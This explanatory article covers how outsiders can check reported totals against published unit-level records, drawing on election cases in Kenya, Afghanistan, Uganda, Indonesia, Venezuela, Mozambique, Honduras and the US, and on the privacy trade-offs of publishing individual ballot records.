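# Publishing Unit-Level Records So That Outsiders Can Check Reported Totals

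## What it means to reconcile a reported total

A reported total is an aggregate figure that an organisation announces, such as the number of votes for a candidate or the share of test questions that an AI system answered correctly. It combines smaller entries. If the organisation also publishes those entries, outsiders can redo the calculation and ask whether any entries are missing or false. Reconciling a reported total means comparing it with the figure recalculated from the entries and explaining every difference.

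Elections are the clearest example. Appel and Stark (2020) argue that local election officials should run "evidence-based elections", in which they find the true winner and also give the electorate convincing evidence that they did. Detailed results can provide part of that evidence. Carolan and Wolf (2017), in *Open Data in Electoral Administration*, a guide for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, include independent tabulation among the uses of open election data, since anyone interested can add up the results and compare the total with the official one.

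### Records, rules and lists

A unit record is the smallest published entry that counts toward a total. It may be the result of one polling station, a single ballot, one payment in a party's accounts or one attempt by an AI system at one question. A useful record includes more than the number being summed. For polling stations, the Open Election Data Initiative's guidance page *Election Results* lists the registered voters, the votes for each contestant, the spoiled and invalid ballots and the number of people who took part. Readers can use these extra fields to check a record for internal consistency, because the valid votes and the rejected ballots have to add up to the ballots cast.

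The counting rule determines which records count, how each one scores and how they combine, which usually involves more than adding everything up. For instance, American voters overseas can send in a federal write-in absentee ballot. According to the US Election Assistance Commission's *Guide to the Canvass*, that ballot does not count if the voter's original ballot also comes back. Two people who apply different rules to the same envelopes can therefore get different totals without either making an arithmetic mistake.

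A manifest lists all the units that should have a record and is fixed independently of the results. The *Election Terminology Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a ballot manifest as a catalogue of all the physical paper ballots and their locations in sequence. The Washington Secretary of State's *Risk-limiting Audit Ballot Manifest* (2024) describes an inventory in which each county lists its storage containers, scanners and batches, with the number of ballots in each batch. The manifest's independence matters most, because a list compiled from the result files will lack whatever those files lack.

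### Three checks

An outsider who has all this can run three checks. In recomputation, the outsider applies the counting rule to the published records and sees whether the result matches the reported total. In a completeness check, the outsider compares the records with the manifest to see whether every unit that should have a record has exactly one, and whether any record belongs to a unit that does not exist. In a source check, the outsider compares the records with the things they describe, such as paper ballots or receipts.

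Accountants divide the work similarly. In *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies, "recalculation" means checking mathematical accuracy. "Completeness" means that every transaction that should be in the accounts is there, and "existence or occurrence" covers, among other things, whether the recorded transactions took place. Occurrence falls under two of the checks, since an invented payment adds an entry that doesn't belong on the list and records a transaction that never happened.

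Researchers on electronic voting also ask who can do the checking. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021), a paper on verifiable voting by mail, uses "counted as cast" for a correct tally of the choices that the authority received, and "eligibility verifiability" for the assurance that the tally includes only eligible votes. Typically any observer can verify both for the whole election. "Cast as intended", the assurance that the authority received what the voter chose, is harder to verify. Methods that let anyone check it exist, but voters usually check their own ballots. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) takes a similar pair of definitions from Smyth, Frink and Clarkson, under which anyone can check that the outcome matches the votes in the collected ballots, and a voter can check that his or her own ballot was collected. Other kinds of total have the same division, since anyone with the file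 can check the arithmetic, but only someone who was at the event or has the original can check a record against what happened.

### Five polling stations

Suppose that a district has five polling stations and two candidates, Adams and Baker. The election commission published the list of stations before the vote, and its counting rule is to add up the valid votes from every station on the list. The correct records are these:

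| Station | Ballots cast | Adams | Baker | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 212 | 180 | 8 |
| 2 | 350 | 148 | 195 | 7 |
| 3 | 480 | 251 | 219 | 10 |
| 4 | 300 | 127 | 168 | 5 |
| 5 | 420 | 205 | 206 | 9 |
| Total | 1,950 | 943 | 968 | 39 |

Adams has 943 votes and loses by 25. The figure to check is the total that the commission reports for Adams.

Suppose the commission publishes all five records correctly but reports 993 votes because a clerk typed a 9 for a 4. Adams now appears to have won. Using only the file, anyone can add up the column, get 943, and find the 50-vote difference. The other two checks don't reveal the error, because the five stations have five records and every record matches its ballots.

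Suppose instead that the arithmetic is right but the record from Station 4 is missing. The commission adds up the remaining four records, reports 816 for Adams and 800 for Baker, and publishes those four records. Recomputation gives 816, as reported, and a source check of the four records would also find no error. The omission shows up only when someone compares the records with the list of five stations. The same comparison would reveal a second copy of Station 3's record, which would put Adams ahead by 7, or a result from a Station 6 that was never opened.

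Falsification is harder to detect. Someone at Station 5 moves 30 votes from Baker to Adams before sending in the result. The record now has 235 votes for Adams, 176 for Baker and 9 invalid, which still add up to 420 ballots. The commission reports 973 for Adams and 938 for Baker, so Adams takes the seat by 35 votes. An outsider who recomputes Adams's total gets 212 + 148 + 251 + 127 + 235 = 973, which matches the reported figure. The completeness check also finds nothing, because all five stations have one record each. Only a source check can catch the change, either by counting the ballots in Station 5's box or by comparing the record with the results form that observers photographed at the station on election night.

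A less careful forger would add 30 votes for Adams without taking any from Baker, leaving the station with 450 ballots but 420 signatures on the voters' list. In Tunisia, such a mismatch is enough to trigger a recount at the station, according to the Open Election Data Initiative. The EAC's guide has a related test for pre-printed ballots, in which poll workers verify that the cast, spoiled and unvoted ballots add up to the number sent to the location. This test checks completeness one level down, which is possible because a station's result is itself a total of ballots.

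Records can be false even when nobody has forged them. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal by Benaloh, Jones and colleagues for auditing elections ballot by ballot, describes a June 2006 primary in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, in which wrongly configured scanners miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and changed two outcomes. The county auditor ordered a hand recount, which corrected the errors. Adding up the scanners' own figures would presumably have confirmed the wrong winners. Benaloh and colleagues likewise say that if a county publishes its cast vote records (the electronic records of the choices that a voting machine read on each ballot), anyone can verify the outcome, provided that the records are accurate.

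In practice, outsiders can sometimes detect missing records without a formal manifest, because they already know of an item that should be listed. In January 2016 the UK Electoral Commission published the Labour Party's spending return for the 2015 general election. Journalists remembered a stone tablet that the party had used to promote its pledges, looked for its cost and found no entry, an omission the Commission's own analysis had missed. Carolan and Wolf report that the Commission opened an investigation two days later, found that the return did not contain all campaign payments and fined the party £20,000.

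### When the sum does not match

*Cast vote records*, which describes a database of ballots from the 2020 US election, gives a formula for the size of a mismatch. For a county *k*, with $N_j^c$ the votes for candidate *j* in the ballot records and $N_j^v$ the official count,

$$\text{discrepancy}_k=\max_j\left|\frac{N_j^c-N_j^v}{N_j^v}\right|$$

The discrepancy is the largest relative gap among the candidates being compared. For the clerk's slip above, the gap is 50/993, or 5.0%, for Adams and zero for Baker, so the discrepancy is 5.0%. For the falsified station, the discrepancy is zero.

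Reconciling a reported total means finding any difference between it and the sum of the unit-level records, then explaining that difference, which is harder. The difference may not be an error. *American election results at the precinct level*, which describes a dataset of US results by voting district, gives several reasons why precinct figures may not add up to the higher-level ones. States often do not certify precinct results, so the official count may include ballots that the precinct file lacks, or exclude ballots that it contains. Votes under a pending court challenge can legitimately be in one file and absent from the other. Some states, including Florida, require the suppression of results from precincts with very few voters. When there is a small clerical error, it may be impossible to tell which level has the wrong number.

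### Repeating the measurement, and trusting an auditor

Recomputing a total reuses the original measurement instead of making a new one. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. Recomputation is a form of reproducibility, where the National Academies in many cases expect almost exact agreement, so a difference of a single vote calls for an explanation. A second election a week later would be a new measurement, and if Adams got 960 votes in it, that would not show that 943 was the wrong count of the first. Even in a source check, people only reread the original ballots and do not ask the voters again.

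A total can therefore reconcile and still be a poor measure of what people wanted to know. In Sarasota County, Florida, in 2006, voting machines recorded no vote for the US House for about 15% of voters. Benaloh and colleagues report two hypotheses, a confusing ballot layout and machine failure, and add that the machines produced too little evidence to show which was right. If the layout was to blame, the records accurately showed what voters did on the screen, and all three checks would have passed.

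An auditor's opinion rests on much the same checks, but its readers perform none of them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor exercises professional judgement to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level, that financial statements are free of material misstatement. Readers have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and immaterial errors may remain. Published records let readers replace some of that trust, but not all of it, with their own arithmetic. The auditor is generally better placed to do the source check. Auditors can get written confirmation from outside parties and inspect original documents, which the PCAOB regards as more reliable than digitised copies, while an outsider usually has only a spreadsheet.

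### The size of the unit

If the commission had published only the district total, a party whose observers had counted 943 votes for Adams would know that 973 was wrong but not where to look. With station records, it can go straight to Station 5 and check 420 ballots instead of 1,950. Small units also keep errors from cancelling out. The EAC advises officials to compare the number of voters with the number of ballots precinct by precinct, because a comparison of grand totals can miss voters who received the wrong version of the ballot. Benaloh and colleagues also note that, when the outcome is correct, audits tend to require less hand counting if each unit has fewer ballots.

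The price is exposure. In almost every US state the list of who voted is public, so if all the voters in a unit chose the same candidate, the result reveals how each of them voted. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, give the expected number of revealed voters in a unit of *N* voters as

$$E[R]=N\sum_h w_h^N$$

where $w_h$ is the probability that a randomly selected voter there supports candidate *h*. Take 2,200 voters who choose independently, each with a 70% chance of backing one candidate and a 30% chance of backing the other. In a hundred units of 22, the formula gives fewer than one revealed voter in all. Cut the same voters into 440 units of five and the figure is about 375.

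Real numbers are much smaller because most units are large. In Maricopa County, Arizona, 2,089,563 people voted in 2020. Kuriwaki and colleagues found that publishing results by precinct would reveal at least one vote choice for 19 of those voters. Publishing results by precinct and voting method would reveal at least one choice for 1,088 voters, and publishing individual ballot records would do so for 3,492, or 0.17%.

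### What outsiders need

For outsiders to reconcile a total, and for the work to have any effect, the following have to be in place:

- A stated counting rule, including what happens to late, duplicate and invalid entries.
- Stable identifiers that tie each record to one unit. A ballot without a serial number can still have one, Benaloh and colleagues point out, in the form of its position in a particular scanner's stack.
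- A manifest from a source other than the results. A commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint published in advance, can later show whether anyone changed it.
- Machine-readable files. Carolan and Wolf advise against PDF wherever another format is feasible, and prefer plain formats such as comma-separated values.
- Fixed versions, so that nobody compares Tuesday's total with Friday's records. The National Academies cite a recommendation to give every version of data and code its own identifier.
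- Access to originals, which means that the originals must exist. In Carteret County, North Carolina, a programming error in 2004 destroyed more than 4,000 votes beyond recovery.
- Someone with the power to correct the total. In 2011 Benaloh and colleagues observed that American audit laws generally had no provisions that would lead to the correction of a wrong outcome, so an audit could find the error and the wrong candidate could still take office.

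## Polling-station results that anyone can add up

Kenya's presidential election of August 2022 is a real counterpart to the district of five polling stations, but with more than 46,000 stations. The electoral commission, the IEBC, put scans of its polling-station result forms on a public website while officials were still adding up the votes. William Ruto's official lead over Raila Odinga was 233,211 votes, or about five per station, so moving three votes from Ruto to Odinga at every station would have changed the winner.

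Kenyans had reason to worry about such changes. The Supreme Court had annulled the 2017 presidential election over irregularities in how the commission transmitted and tallied the results. The petitioners' main complaint was that the commission had announced a winner before receiving all the station forms.

### From the ballot box to the national total

*Carter Center Election Expert Mission to Kenya 2022* (2023), the final report of a small team that studied the election's technology, describes three paper forms used to total the votes. Officials at each station count the ballots, and the presiding officer writes the result on Form 34A. At 290 constituency centres, clerks combine the station results into a Form 34B for each constituency. One more Form 34B covers voters abroad. The national centre in Nairobi combines the 34Bs into a single Form 34C, which gives the official result.

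Form 34A exists in several copies from the start. Nation's *IEBC*, a newspaper report on the commission's rules before the vote, describes a form with one original and five carbon copies. The presiding officer photographs the original with a tablet, which sends the image to the tallying centres and the public website. The original goes to the constituency centre in a tamper-proof envelope, and the agents of the four candidates each take a carbon copy. A figure can still change at every step:

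| Step | How a figure can change | What can reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Officials count the ballots | They misread ballots or put them on the wrong pile | Party agents watching the count, or a recount |
| The presiding officer fills in Form 34A | A slip of the pen or a false entry | A recount, and sometimes the form's own arithmetic |
| The form travels to the constituency centre | Someone alters or replaces it | The scan and the agents' copies |
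| Clerks enter the figures for Form 34B | A typing error or a false entry | Comparing Form 34B with the station forms |
| The national centre compiles Form 34C | A wrong sum or an omitted constituency | Adding up the constituency forms |

Public scans help with the last three steps but do little for the first two, because the photograph and the carbon copies reproduce whatever the presiding officer wrote. The Carter Center therefore lists honest presiding officers and alert party agents among the assumptions behind the system. Some of the people it interviewed doubted that agents could be relied on, because someone might bribe or coerce them in a rival party's stronghold. Agents may also be absent. A commission official later testified that no candidate had an agent at one station in Tiaty constituency.

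The commission's chair, Wafula Chebukati, told the campaigns that if a Form 34B differed from a station's Form 34A, the commission would take the 34A as correct. If the 34A itself was wrong, only the Supreme Court could correct it, on a petition. This rule makes outside checking simpler because someone who adds up the 34As is using the same records that legally determine the result.

Section 39 of the *Elections Act*, as published by Kenya Law, also requires the commission to put the polling result forms of a presidential election on a public portal. This duty already existed in 2017, when petitioners complained that the figures on the commission's website differed from those on the constituency forms.

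### Adding up 46,000 pictures

By 2:40 p.m. on 10 August, less than 24 hours after the polls closed, the portal had scans from 97.71% of the stations, according to The Carter Center's *Preliminary Report* (2022). Two days later it had scans from more than 99%.

A total covering 97.71% of polling stations still leaves out about 1,060 of them. At the average of 310 ballots per station, those stations would have held about 328,000 ballots, more than Ruto's final lead. An early total from the portal could therefore show that the race was close but could not prove who had won.

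An outsider would also have needed to know how many forms to expect. The Carter Center gives 46,229 stations, the Supreme Court 46,231 and the Elections Observation Group (ELOG), a coalition of Kenyan citizen observers, 46,233. According to the commission's evidence in court, the final total excluded six stations hit by violence. These differences are tiny, but anyone who is a few forms short has to find out whether those forms are missing or never existed.

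The bigger obstacle was that the portal held pictures of handwritten numbers. A spreadsheet can't add numbers in a photograph until somebody reads them and types them in. Software can read some handwriting, but a person still has to check a blurred 1 that could be a 7.

Typing in the results for four candidates at 46,229 stations means entering 184,916 figures. If a clerk needs one minute per form, the job takes about 770 hours, or nearly eight hours for a team of a hundred. If the clerks mistype one figure in a thousand, about 185 figures will be wrong, and an error in the hundreds column can change a candidate's total by hundreds of votes. Having two clerks type every form separately and comparing the results catches most errors but doubles the labour. Clerks can also check that the candidates' votes on each form add up to the valid votes written below them.

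Kenyan news organisations recruited hundreds of people to type figures from the images into spreadsheets, according to Stabroek News' *Dead heat for Kenya presidency as election results trickle in* (2022). The Citizen's *Kenya Decides* reports that political parties, civil society groups and members of the public were also free to run their own tallies.

The broadcasters' totals soon diverged. The Standard's *Why media houses are streaming different presidential results* explained that forms reached the portal in no particular order and that newsrooms processed them at different speeds, depending on how many clerks they had and how much of the work they had automated. According to Poynter (2022), people joked that anyone who disliked the result could change the channel. GIGA, a German research institute, also describes initial confusion over the media tallies.

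These totals could all have been correct. A newsroom that had entered 20,000 forms from one set of regions was adding up results from different polling stations than a rival that had entered 25,000 from another. Viewers could have compared the totals if each newsroom had published the list of stations it had included, or if they had all entered the stations in the same order.

On the evening of Thursday 11 August, the broadcasters suddenly paused their tallies with about 10% of the vote still to count, and gave varying reasons. ELOG's *From the Ballot to the Portal* criticises the pause, which, together with a lack of updates from the commission, brought back tension that the earlier openness had eased. The scans remained public, so the parties could keep adding up the results. ELOG also made its own estimate using observers at a sample of polling stations, and the official result fell within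 the estimated range for all four candidates.

Checking the final addition requires no clerks. The announced totals were 7,176,141 for Ruto, 6,942,930 for Odinga, 61,969 for George Wajackoyah and 31,987 for David Mwaure, which add up to 14,213,027. In its judgment, the Supreme Court used the commission's numbers and put the valid votes at 14,213,137, which is 110 more.

The difference matters little here. A candidate needs more than half of the votes to win in the first round, and Ruto exceeded half by more than 69,000 votes on either figure. His margin depended more on the court's ruling that "votes cast" means valid votes only. If the 113,614 rejected ballots had also counted, he would have exceeded half by only about 12,800 votes.

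### What the Supreme Court found

The published forms also let people look for errors in individual records. The newspaper Nation checked a sample of 233 forms, and its *Sample of IEBC forms 34A reveals errors in presidential tally* reported votes that it could not account for. This could mean that the final tally was wrong. The concern is fair, but bad arithmetic on a form does not show which candidate gained, if any. The form's design may have contributed to the errors. The court later suggested that the commission simplify it, with a single entry for total valid votes and a column for stray ballots, which are ballots put in the wrong box. Voters can easily make this mistake when they vote in six elections at once.

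Odinga's petition alleged a fraud that adding up the results again could not detect. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022), he and his allies claimed that someone had intercepted 11,000 forms on their way to the portal and moved votes from Odinga to Ruto without changing any station's total, much as in the falsified record from Station 5. As proof, they offered forms from 41 stations, which they said had come from their own agents and which differed from the portal by 2,793 votes in all.

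That is about 68 votes per station. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so it would have taken the same shift at about 1,700 stations to erase Ruto's lead. The petitioners argued that the 41 stations were part of such a pattern.

The judges could test this because the same result was recorded in several places. The court's registrar supervised an inspection, with the parties' representatives present. The original forms from the contested stations matched both the scans on the portal and the certified copies the commission had given the court.

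The inspection also went behind the forms. Officials recounted the ballots from 47 stations and carried out a further check of 41. One station on the petitioners' list turned out not to exist. The recount agreed with the form everywhere except at four stations:

- At Chepkutum, one vote for Odinga had gone to Ruto.
- At Nandi Hills, Odinga had one vote too few.
- At Kapsuser, the total of valid votes was wrong, but each candidate's figure was right.
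- At Sinderet, the form was missing from the ballot box, but the recount matched the figures in the national tally.

The errors had cost Odinga two votes.

Two of Odinga's lawyers had submitted the petitioners' own forms in sworn statements, but none of the agents who had supposedly supplied them testified. Commission officials pointed out that the forms did not look like carbon copies and argued that someone had downloaded the scans and edited them. An agent of Odinga's own coalition then produced the copy he had sent to his party from his station, and it matched the scan on the portal. The court found the lawyers' evidence not credible. Publication protected the commission against false accusations here, but if the officials were right, it also gave the forgers clean images to edit.

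One scan, from Gacharaigu Primary School, showed the name of Jose Camargo, a foreign contractor, and a lawyer told the judges that Camargo must have tampered with the form. The scan alone could not settle the point, but the commission brought the paper original to court, and the name was not on it. The judges accepted the commission's explanation that the presiding officer had photographed the form on top of another sheet that bore the name.

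The recounts covered about 0.2% of the country's stations, and the court ordered them at the petitioners' request, not by random draw. They are strong evidence against the specific accusations but weaker evidence about the stations that nobody examined. The petitioners also bore the burden of proof and had little time to build a case, since the constitution gives the court 14 days.

The benefit of publishing the station forms was clearest when the commission itself split. Minutes before the chair declared the result, four of the seven commissioners appeared at a Nairobi hotel and disowned it as "opaque". Because the forms were public, Kenyans could ask the four to identify a wrong one instead of having to choose which faction to believe. The judges noted that the commissioners produced no document showing that the result would have been substantially different, and they unanimously upheld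 the result.

### Photographing the tallies before anyone can change them

Kenya's experience cannot show whether public forms deter fraud, because nobody knows what officials would have done without the portal. Two field experiments provide better evidence. In the first, *Institutional corruption and election fraud*, Callen and Long (2015) studied the 2010 Afghan parliamentary election. Many countries require officials to post a copy of the result outside the polling centre. Field monitors photographed these posted tallies before officials passed the results to higher levels, and the researchers compared the photographs with the official figures for the same centres, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL.

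The two sets of figures would be identical in a clean count. They differed at nearly four out of five of the centres where the researchers could compare them. Some of these differences may have been innocent corrections, but the changes tended to favour candidates with connections to election officials, which is harder to explain innocently.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the 471 polling centres in the sample and gave each manager a letter announcing that someone would photograph the tally and compare it with the official result. The other centres got no letter, so any systematic difference between the two groups should come from the announcement.

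Callen and Long report that theft of election materials fell by about 60%. Politically powerful candidates received about 15 votes at a polling location instead of about 21, which Callen and Long describe as a reduction of roughly 25%. Candidates with ties to the officials who added up their constituency's results lost about 6.5 votes. These vote figures are small because each is for a single candidate at a single location. The experiment also cannot fully rule out that some cheating moved to centres outside the sample, where nobody was taking photographs.

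Callen, Gibson, Jung and Long ran a similar test in Uganda's 2011 presidential election and published it in 2016 as *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology*. Randomly chosen polling officials again received letters saying that researchers would photograph their tallies and compare them with the official results. Officials who got a letter were more likely to post the tally, as the law required. Their tallies contained fewer runs of consecutive digits, which are a common sign of invented numbers. They also showed a lower vote share for the incumbent president.

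In both countries the researchers could check results without access to the commission's computers. They compared a photograph of the result that officials had displayed in public with the official figures for the same polling place. This comparison isn't possible if the authority publishes only district totals.

### When the authority publishes, and when it does not

Indonesia's presidential election of July 2014 shows that outsiders can add up results with few resources. Both candidates, Joko Widodo and Prabowo Subianto, claimed victory on election night, each citing polling firms that had counted samples of stations. The election commission posted scans of the forms from nearly 480,000 stations online but did not publish a running total. Ainun Najib, an Indonesian programmer in Singapore, and a few friends built a website called Kawal Pemilu ("Guard the Election"), where about 700 volunteers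 typed in the figures.

The volunteers' total gave Widodo about 53%, and the official result, announced later, was 53.15%. Prabowo challenged the result in the Constitutional Court, which rejected his case. The volunteers had only the forms to work from, but they showed that the commission had not changed the result while adding up the counts, the stage where many people feared manipulation.

Voting machines in Venezuela print a tally sheet at the end of the day, and party witnesses can take a copy. After the presidential election of 28 July 2024, the National Electoral Council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner. In its final figures, he had about 52% of the vote and Edmundo González had about 43%. The council published no breakdown by station or machine and said that a cyberattack had disrupted the transmission of results. The opposition posted copies of the tally sheets from more than 80%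 of the machines. On those sheets, González had about two thirds of the vote.

These sheets carry a code that software can read, so nobody had to type in the numbers. The Associated Press processed sheets from 79% of the machines and found 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. If the published sheets are genuine, the missing ones can't hold enough votes for Maduro's official victory to be correct. At the same turnout, the other 21% of the machines would hold about 2.7 million votes, and González's lead was almost 3.8 million.

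The main question was therefore whether the sheets were genuine. The government called them forgeries, and in August the country's supreme court confirmed Maduro's victory after its own review, though no machine-by-machine results were published. The Associated Press could not independently verify the sheets. A United Nations panel of experts examined a sample and found that they had all the security features of the original documents. It added that announcing a winner without publishing detailed results had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections. The Carter Center, which had observers in the country, concluded that the election did not meet international standards and could not be considered democratic.

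The evidence that González won is much stronger than the evidence that Maduro did. The authority could have answered the opposition's figures by publishing its own sheet for each machine, which would have let everyone see where the two differed, but it never did. Maduro nevertheless took office in January 2025.

Mozambique's electoral authorities released station results after earlier elections but not after the general election of October 2024. European Union observers reported unjustified alterations of results at polling stations and in districts. The electoral commission gave the ruling party's candidate, Daniel Chapo, about 71% of the vote and his main rival, Venâncio Mondlane, about 20%. In December the Constitutional Council changed these figures to 65% and 24% and confirmed Chapo as the winner. Without the station results, outsiders could not check either set of figures against them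 or work out which stations accounted for the change. Hundreds of people died in months of protests over the election.

Publishing tally sheets does not always settle a dispute over the result. In Honduras's presidential election of 30 November 2025, the electoral commission put scans of the sheets online during the count. Nasry Asfura and Salvador Nasralla were less than one percentage point apart, and about 15% of the sheets had inconsistencies, more than enough to decide the race. Officials had to review those sheets by hand. The commission declared Asfura the winner on 24 December, but Nasralla refused to accept the result and demanded a full recount.

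Everyone in Honduras could see the same faulty sheets, but adding them up could not correct them. To do that, an institution that both sides trusted had to count the ballots. Kenya's court had been able to open the disputed boxes, and it found almost nothing wrong.

### What observers ask for

The older international standards concentrate on who may watch the count. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996), which interprets the treaty right to vote, calls for independent scrutiny of voting and counting, and for officials to count the votes with the candidates or their agents present. The *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2002), from the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, adds that observers and candidates' representatives must have access to the records and that officials must send results openly to higher election authorities. Neither document requires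 officials to publish a file of every station's results online.

Observer missions now commonly ask for results to be published by polling station. In Mozambique, the European Union's mission called this a strong safeguard for the integrity of the results. The Open Election Data Initiative also wants machine-readable files, which would have spared Kenya's newsrooms most of the typing they did from scanned forms. The scans would still be worth publishing, because a spreadsheet has no signatures or handwriting to compare with the original.

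The missions also ask about the software. The Carter Center noted that before election day the Kenyan commission had published no design documents, code reviews or security tests for the system that checked the results, and that the Center's experts could find no documentation for the program that produced the national form. These gaps matter, but they would matter more if the public had only the program's output and no station forms to add up.

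## Records of every ballot, and the secrecy of the vote

Each of Kenya's public forms covers about 310 ballots, so anyone who doubts a form has to open a ballot box to check it. Many American counties can publish a record of each ballot, because their scanners create one electronically. In some places anybody can download these records, add up the votes for each precinct (the American voting district) and for the whole county, and compare the county total with the certified result. But the records may also help someone work out how a particular person voted.

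### Paper, picture and spreadsheet

When a voter feeds a paper ballot into a scanner, the county can have three records of the same vote. The paper has the original marks. The ballot image is a digital picture of the paper. The cast vote record lists the choices the machine read from the ballot, often as one row in a spreadsheet with a column for each contest.

Only the paper ballot exists independently of the scanner's software, so it is the best evidence of what the voter marked, provided nobody has swapped or altered it since. The public usually cannot handle the paper, but outsiders can use the scanned images to check how the machine interpreted the marks. In the Iowa primary where wrongly configured scanners changed two outcomes, the images would probably have shown marks beside one name where the machine had recorded votes for another. Outsiders can't confirm from an image alone that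 it matches the paper, because the equipment that interpreted the marks also produced the image.

Cast vote records are easier to add up than ballot images or paper ballots, but they contain less information. An "undervote" in the file can mean that the voter skipped the contest or that the scanner could not interpret the mark, and only the ballot image or the paper ballot can show which.

Images also show handwriting, corrections and names that are not in the spreadsheet. Kuriwaki and colleagues cite an exhaustive search that found signatures on 22 of the 118,216 ballots in Leon County, Florida, in the 2022 general election. Somebody has to find and black out such details before an office posts its images, as Hinkle, Walker and Orey (2023) point out in *Implications of Making Ballot Images and Cast Vote Records Public*, an explainer for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.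 Cast vote records need no such manual redaction and take up much less storage.

### From 467 files to 362 counties

*Cast vote records* describes a database of 42.7 million voters' ballots from the 2020 general election. People who wanted to investigate whether the presidential result was valid had requested the raw files under state open-records laws, and an activist named O'Donnell posted them on a website. The site held 467 files, 464 covering single counties and three covering whole states (Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island).

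The researchers who built the database worked in five steps:

1. They converted the files to one format. Each manufacturer's machines had their own layout, and about 15% of the counties had files that weren't tables at all. Party labels, candidates' names and codes for invalid votes also varied. Two groups did the initial work separately, so that one team's coding mistake would not spread to every county.
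2. They gave each voter's ballot an identifier. In about 30 counties, long ballots had gone through the scanners as separate pages. The researchers could rejoin the pages in about 20 of them, but in the other ten, including Los Angeles, the link was gone for good.
3. They added up the votes in six offices, from president to state legislator, and compared the sums with official results.
4. They kept a county only if no Republican, Democratic or Libertarian candidate's total differed from the official one by more than 1%.
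5. They matched precinct names to a national list, using similar spellings and similar vote counts where the names differed.

This left 362 counties in 20 states. In 258 of them, every candidate's total matched exactly, and in the other 104 at least one candidate's total was off by up to 1%. The researchers also matched 23,139 precincts to official presidential results. The counts matched exactly in 20,139 of these precincts and to within three votes in 21,773.

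The 1% rule is strict for minor candidates and lenient for major ones. If a Libertarian received 200 votes in a county and the file is three votes short, the gap is 1.5% and the whole county drops out. For a candidate with 400,000 votes, the file could be 4,000 short without breaking the rule. The rule also removes the worst files before anyone counts the matches, so 258 out of 362 is not an estimate of how often American ballot files agree with official results.

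In three states every county passed, so the whole state's presidential vote can serve as a test. These are the combined votes for Joe Biden, Donald Trump and the Libertarian Jo Jorgensen:

| State | Ballot records | Official result | Difference | Share of official votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1,387,901 | 1,387,957 | 56 | 0.004% |
| Rhode Island | 512,238 | 512,461 | 223 | 0.044% |
| Delaware | 500,227 | 501,871 | 1,644 | 0.33% |

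Nevada's records lack about one vote in 25,000. Delaware's lack about one in 305, a much larger gap but still small compared with Biden's lead there of more than 90,000 votes. Combined figures like these could hide errors that cancel out, such as 100 votes too many for Trump and 100 too few for Biden. The test for each candidate in each county guards against that.

### Where the other votes were

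A ballot can count without producing a cast vote record. Some counties hand-counted a batch of ballots, so whole precincts were missing from their files. Provisional ballots, which voters cast while officials check their eligibility, and damaged ballots may also reach the official total without going through a scanner. The files that O'Donnell posted for Santa Rosa County in Florida and Cuyahoga County in Ohio appeared to lack all mailed votes, perhaps because a different machine had counted them. Thirteen counties in Colorado and California had removed the choices of small groups of voters to protect those voters' privacy.

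Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, had several problems. A neighbouring county held the records for two precincts that straddled the border, and in three other places the file contained a town's record that belonged to another county. Scanners failed in two precincts, so officials counted those ballots by hand. In 25 more precincts the file was one vote short. These explanations came from a letter the clerk's office wrote in 2021, and nobody could have worked them all out from the spreadsheet. *Cast vote records* leaves many smaller gaps in other counties unexplained because public data could not resolve them and the researchers did not want to burden overworked clerks with questions.

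The researchers stress that none of this amounts to an audit of the election. They took the official results as correct and used them to decide which files to trust. If a county had certified a badly wrong result while its ballot records were right, they would have excluded the county from the database. And if someone had tampered with the paper ballots before they were scanned, the records would have matched the false total. *Cast vote records* calls such files "neither sufficient nor necessary to rule out election malfeasance". They aren't necessary because officials can examine the paper ballots directly.

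### How a total gives away a vote

An American ballot has no name on it, but the public list of voters usually gives each person's address, which anyone can use to find that person's precinct and ballot style (the set of contests in which they could vote). The list may also show whether the person voted by mail or in person. Ballot records also include the precinct, ballot style and voting method, so someone can use these details to match a group of names to a group of ballots, much as researchers have matched names to medical records.

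Kuriwaki and colleagues use an example with 30 voters who live in one precinct and have the same ballot style:

| Voting method | President | Tax referendum |
|---|---|---|
| In person, 10 voters | Trump 10, Biden 0 | Yes 6, No 0, blank 4 |
| By mail, 20 voters | Trump 19, Biden 1 | Yes 17, No 2, blank 1 |

The voter list names the ten people who voted in person. All ten ballots are for Trump, so anyone can tell how each of the ten voted for president. Nobody can tell from these records which six supported the tax, but anyone can see that none of the ten opposed it. The one mail voter who chose Biden can deduce that the other 19 chose Trump, but nobody else can be sure of any mail voter's choice except their own.

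Kuriwaki and colleagues use "vote revelation" to mean that a voter's choice can be known with certainty because everyone in a group voted the same way. In their analysis, a file of individual ballots reveals exactly as much as a table of totals by precinct, ballot style and voting method. That is correct for an outsider whose only other information is the voter list, but not for one who also knows something about a single vote. Suppose a group has only one Biden supporter, and she has told a neighbour about her choice. He learns nothing more about her from the table, but in the ballot file he can find the group's only Biden ballot and see how she voted in every other contest.

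A vote buyer could also check how a seller voted in the same way. Hinkle and colleagues describe a buyer who tells the seller to write in an agreed name or fill in minor contests in an unusual pattern, then looks for that ballot in the file. Where voters rank candidates, a complete ranking is nearly always unique, so it could identify the ballot. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider vote buying a lesser worry because it is a federal crime and many states already let voters share photographs of their marked ballots.

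By their count, the ballot records would have exposed 3,492 voters in Maricopa County in 2020 through groups in which everyone voted the same way, compared with 19 for precinct totals. The county had already published totals by precinct and voting method, which exposed 1,088 of the 3,492, so the ballot records would have exposed another 2,404.

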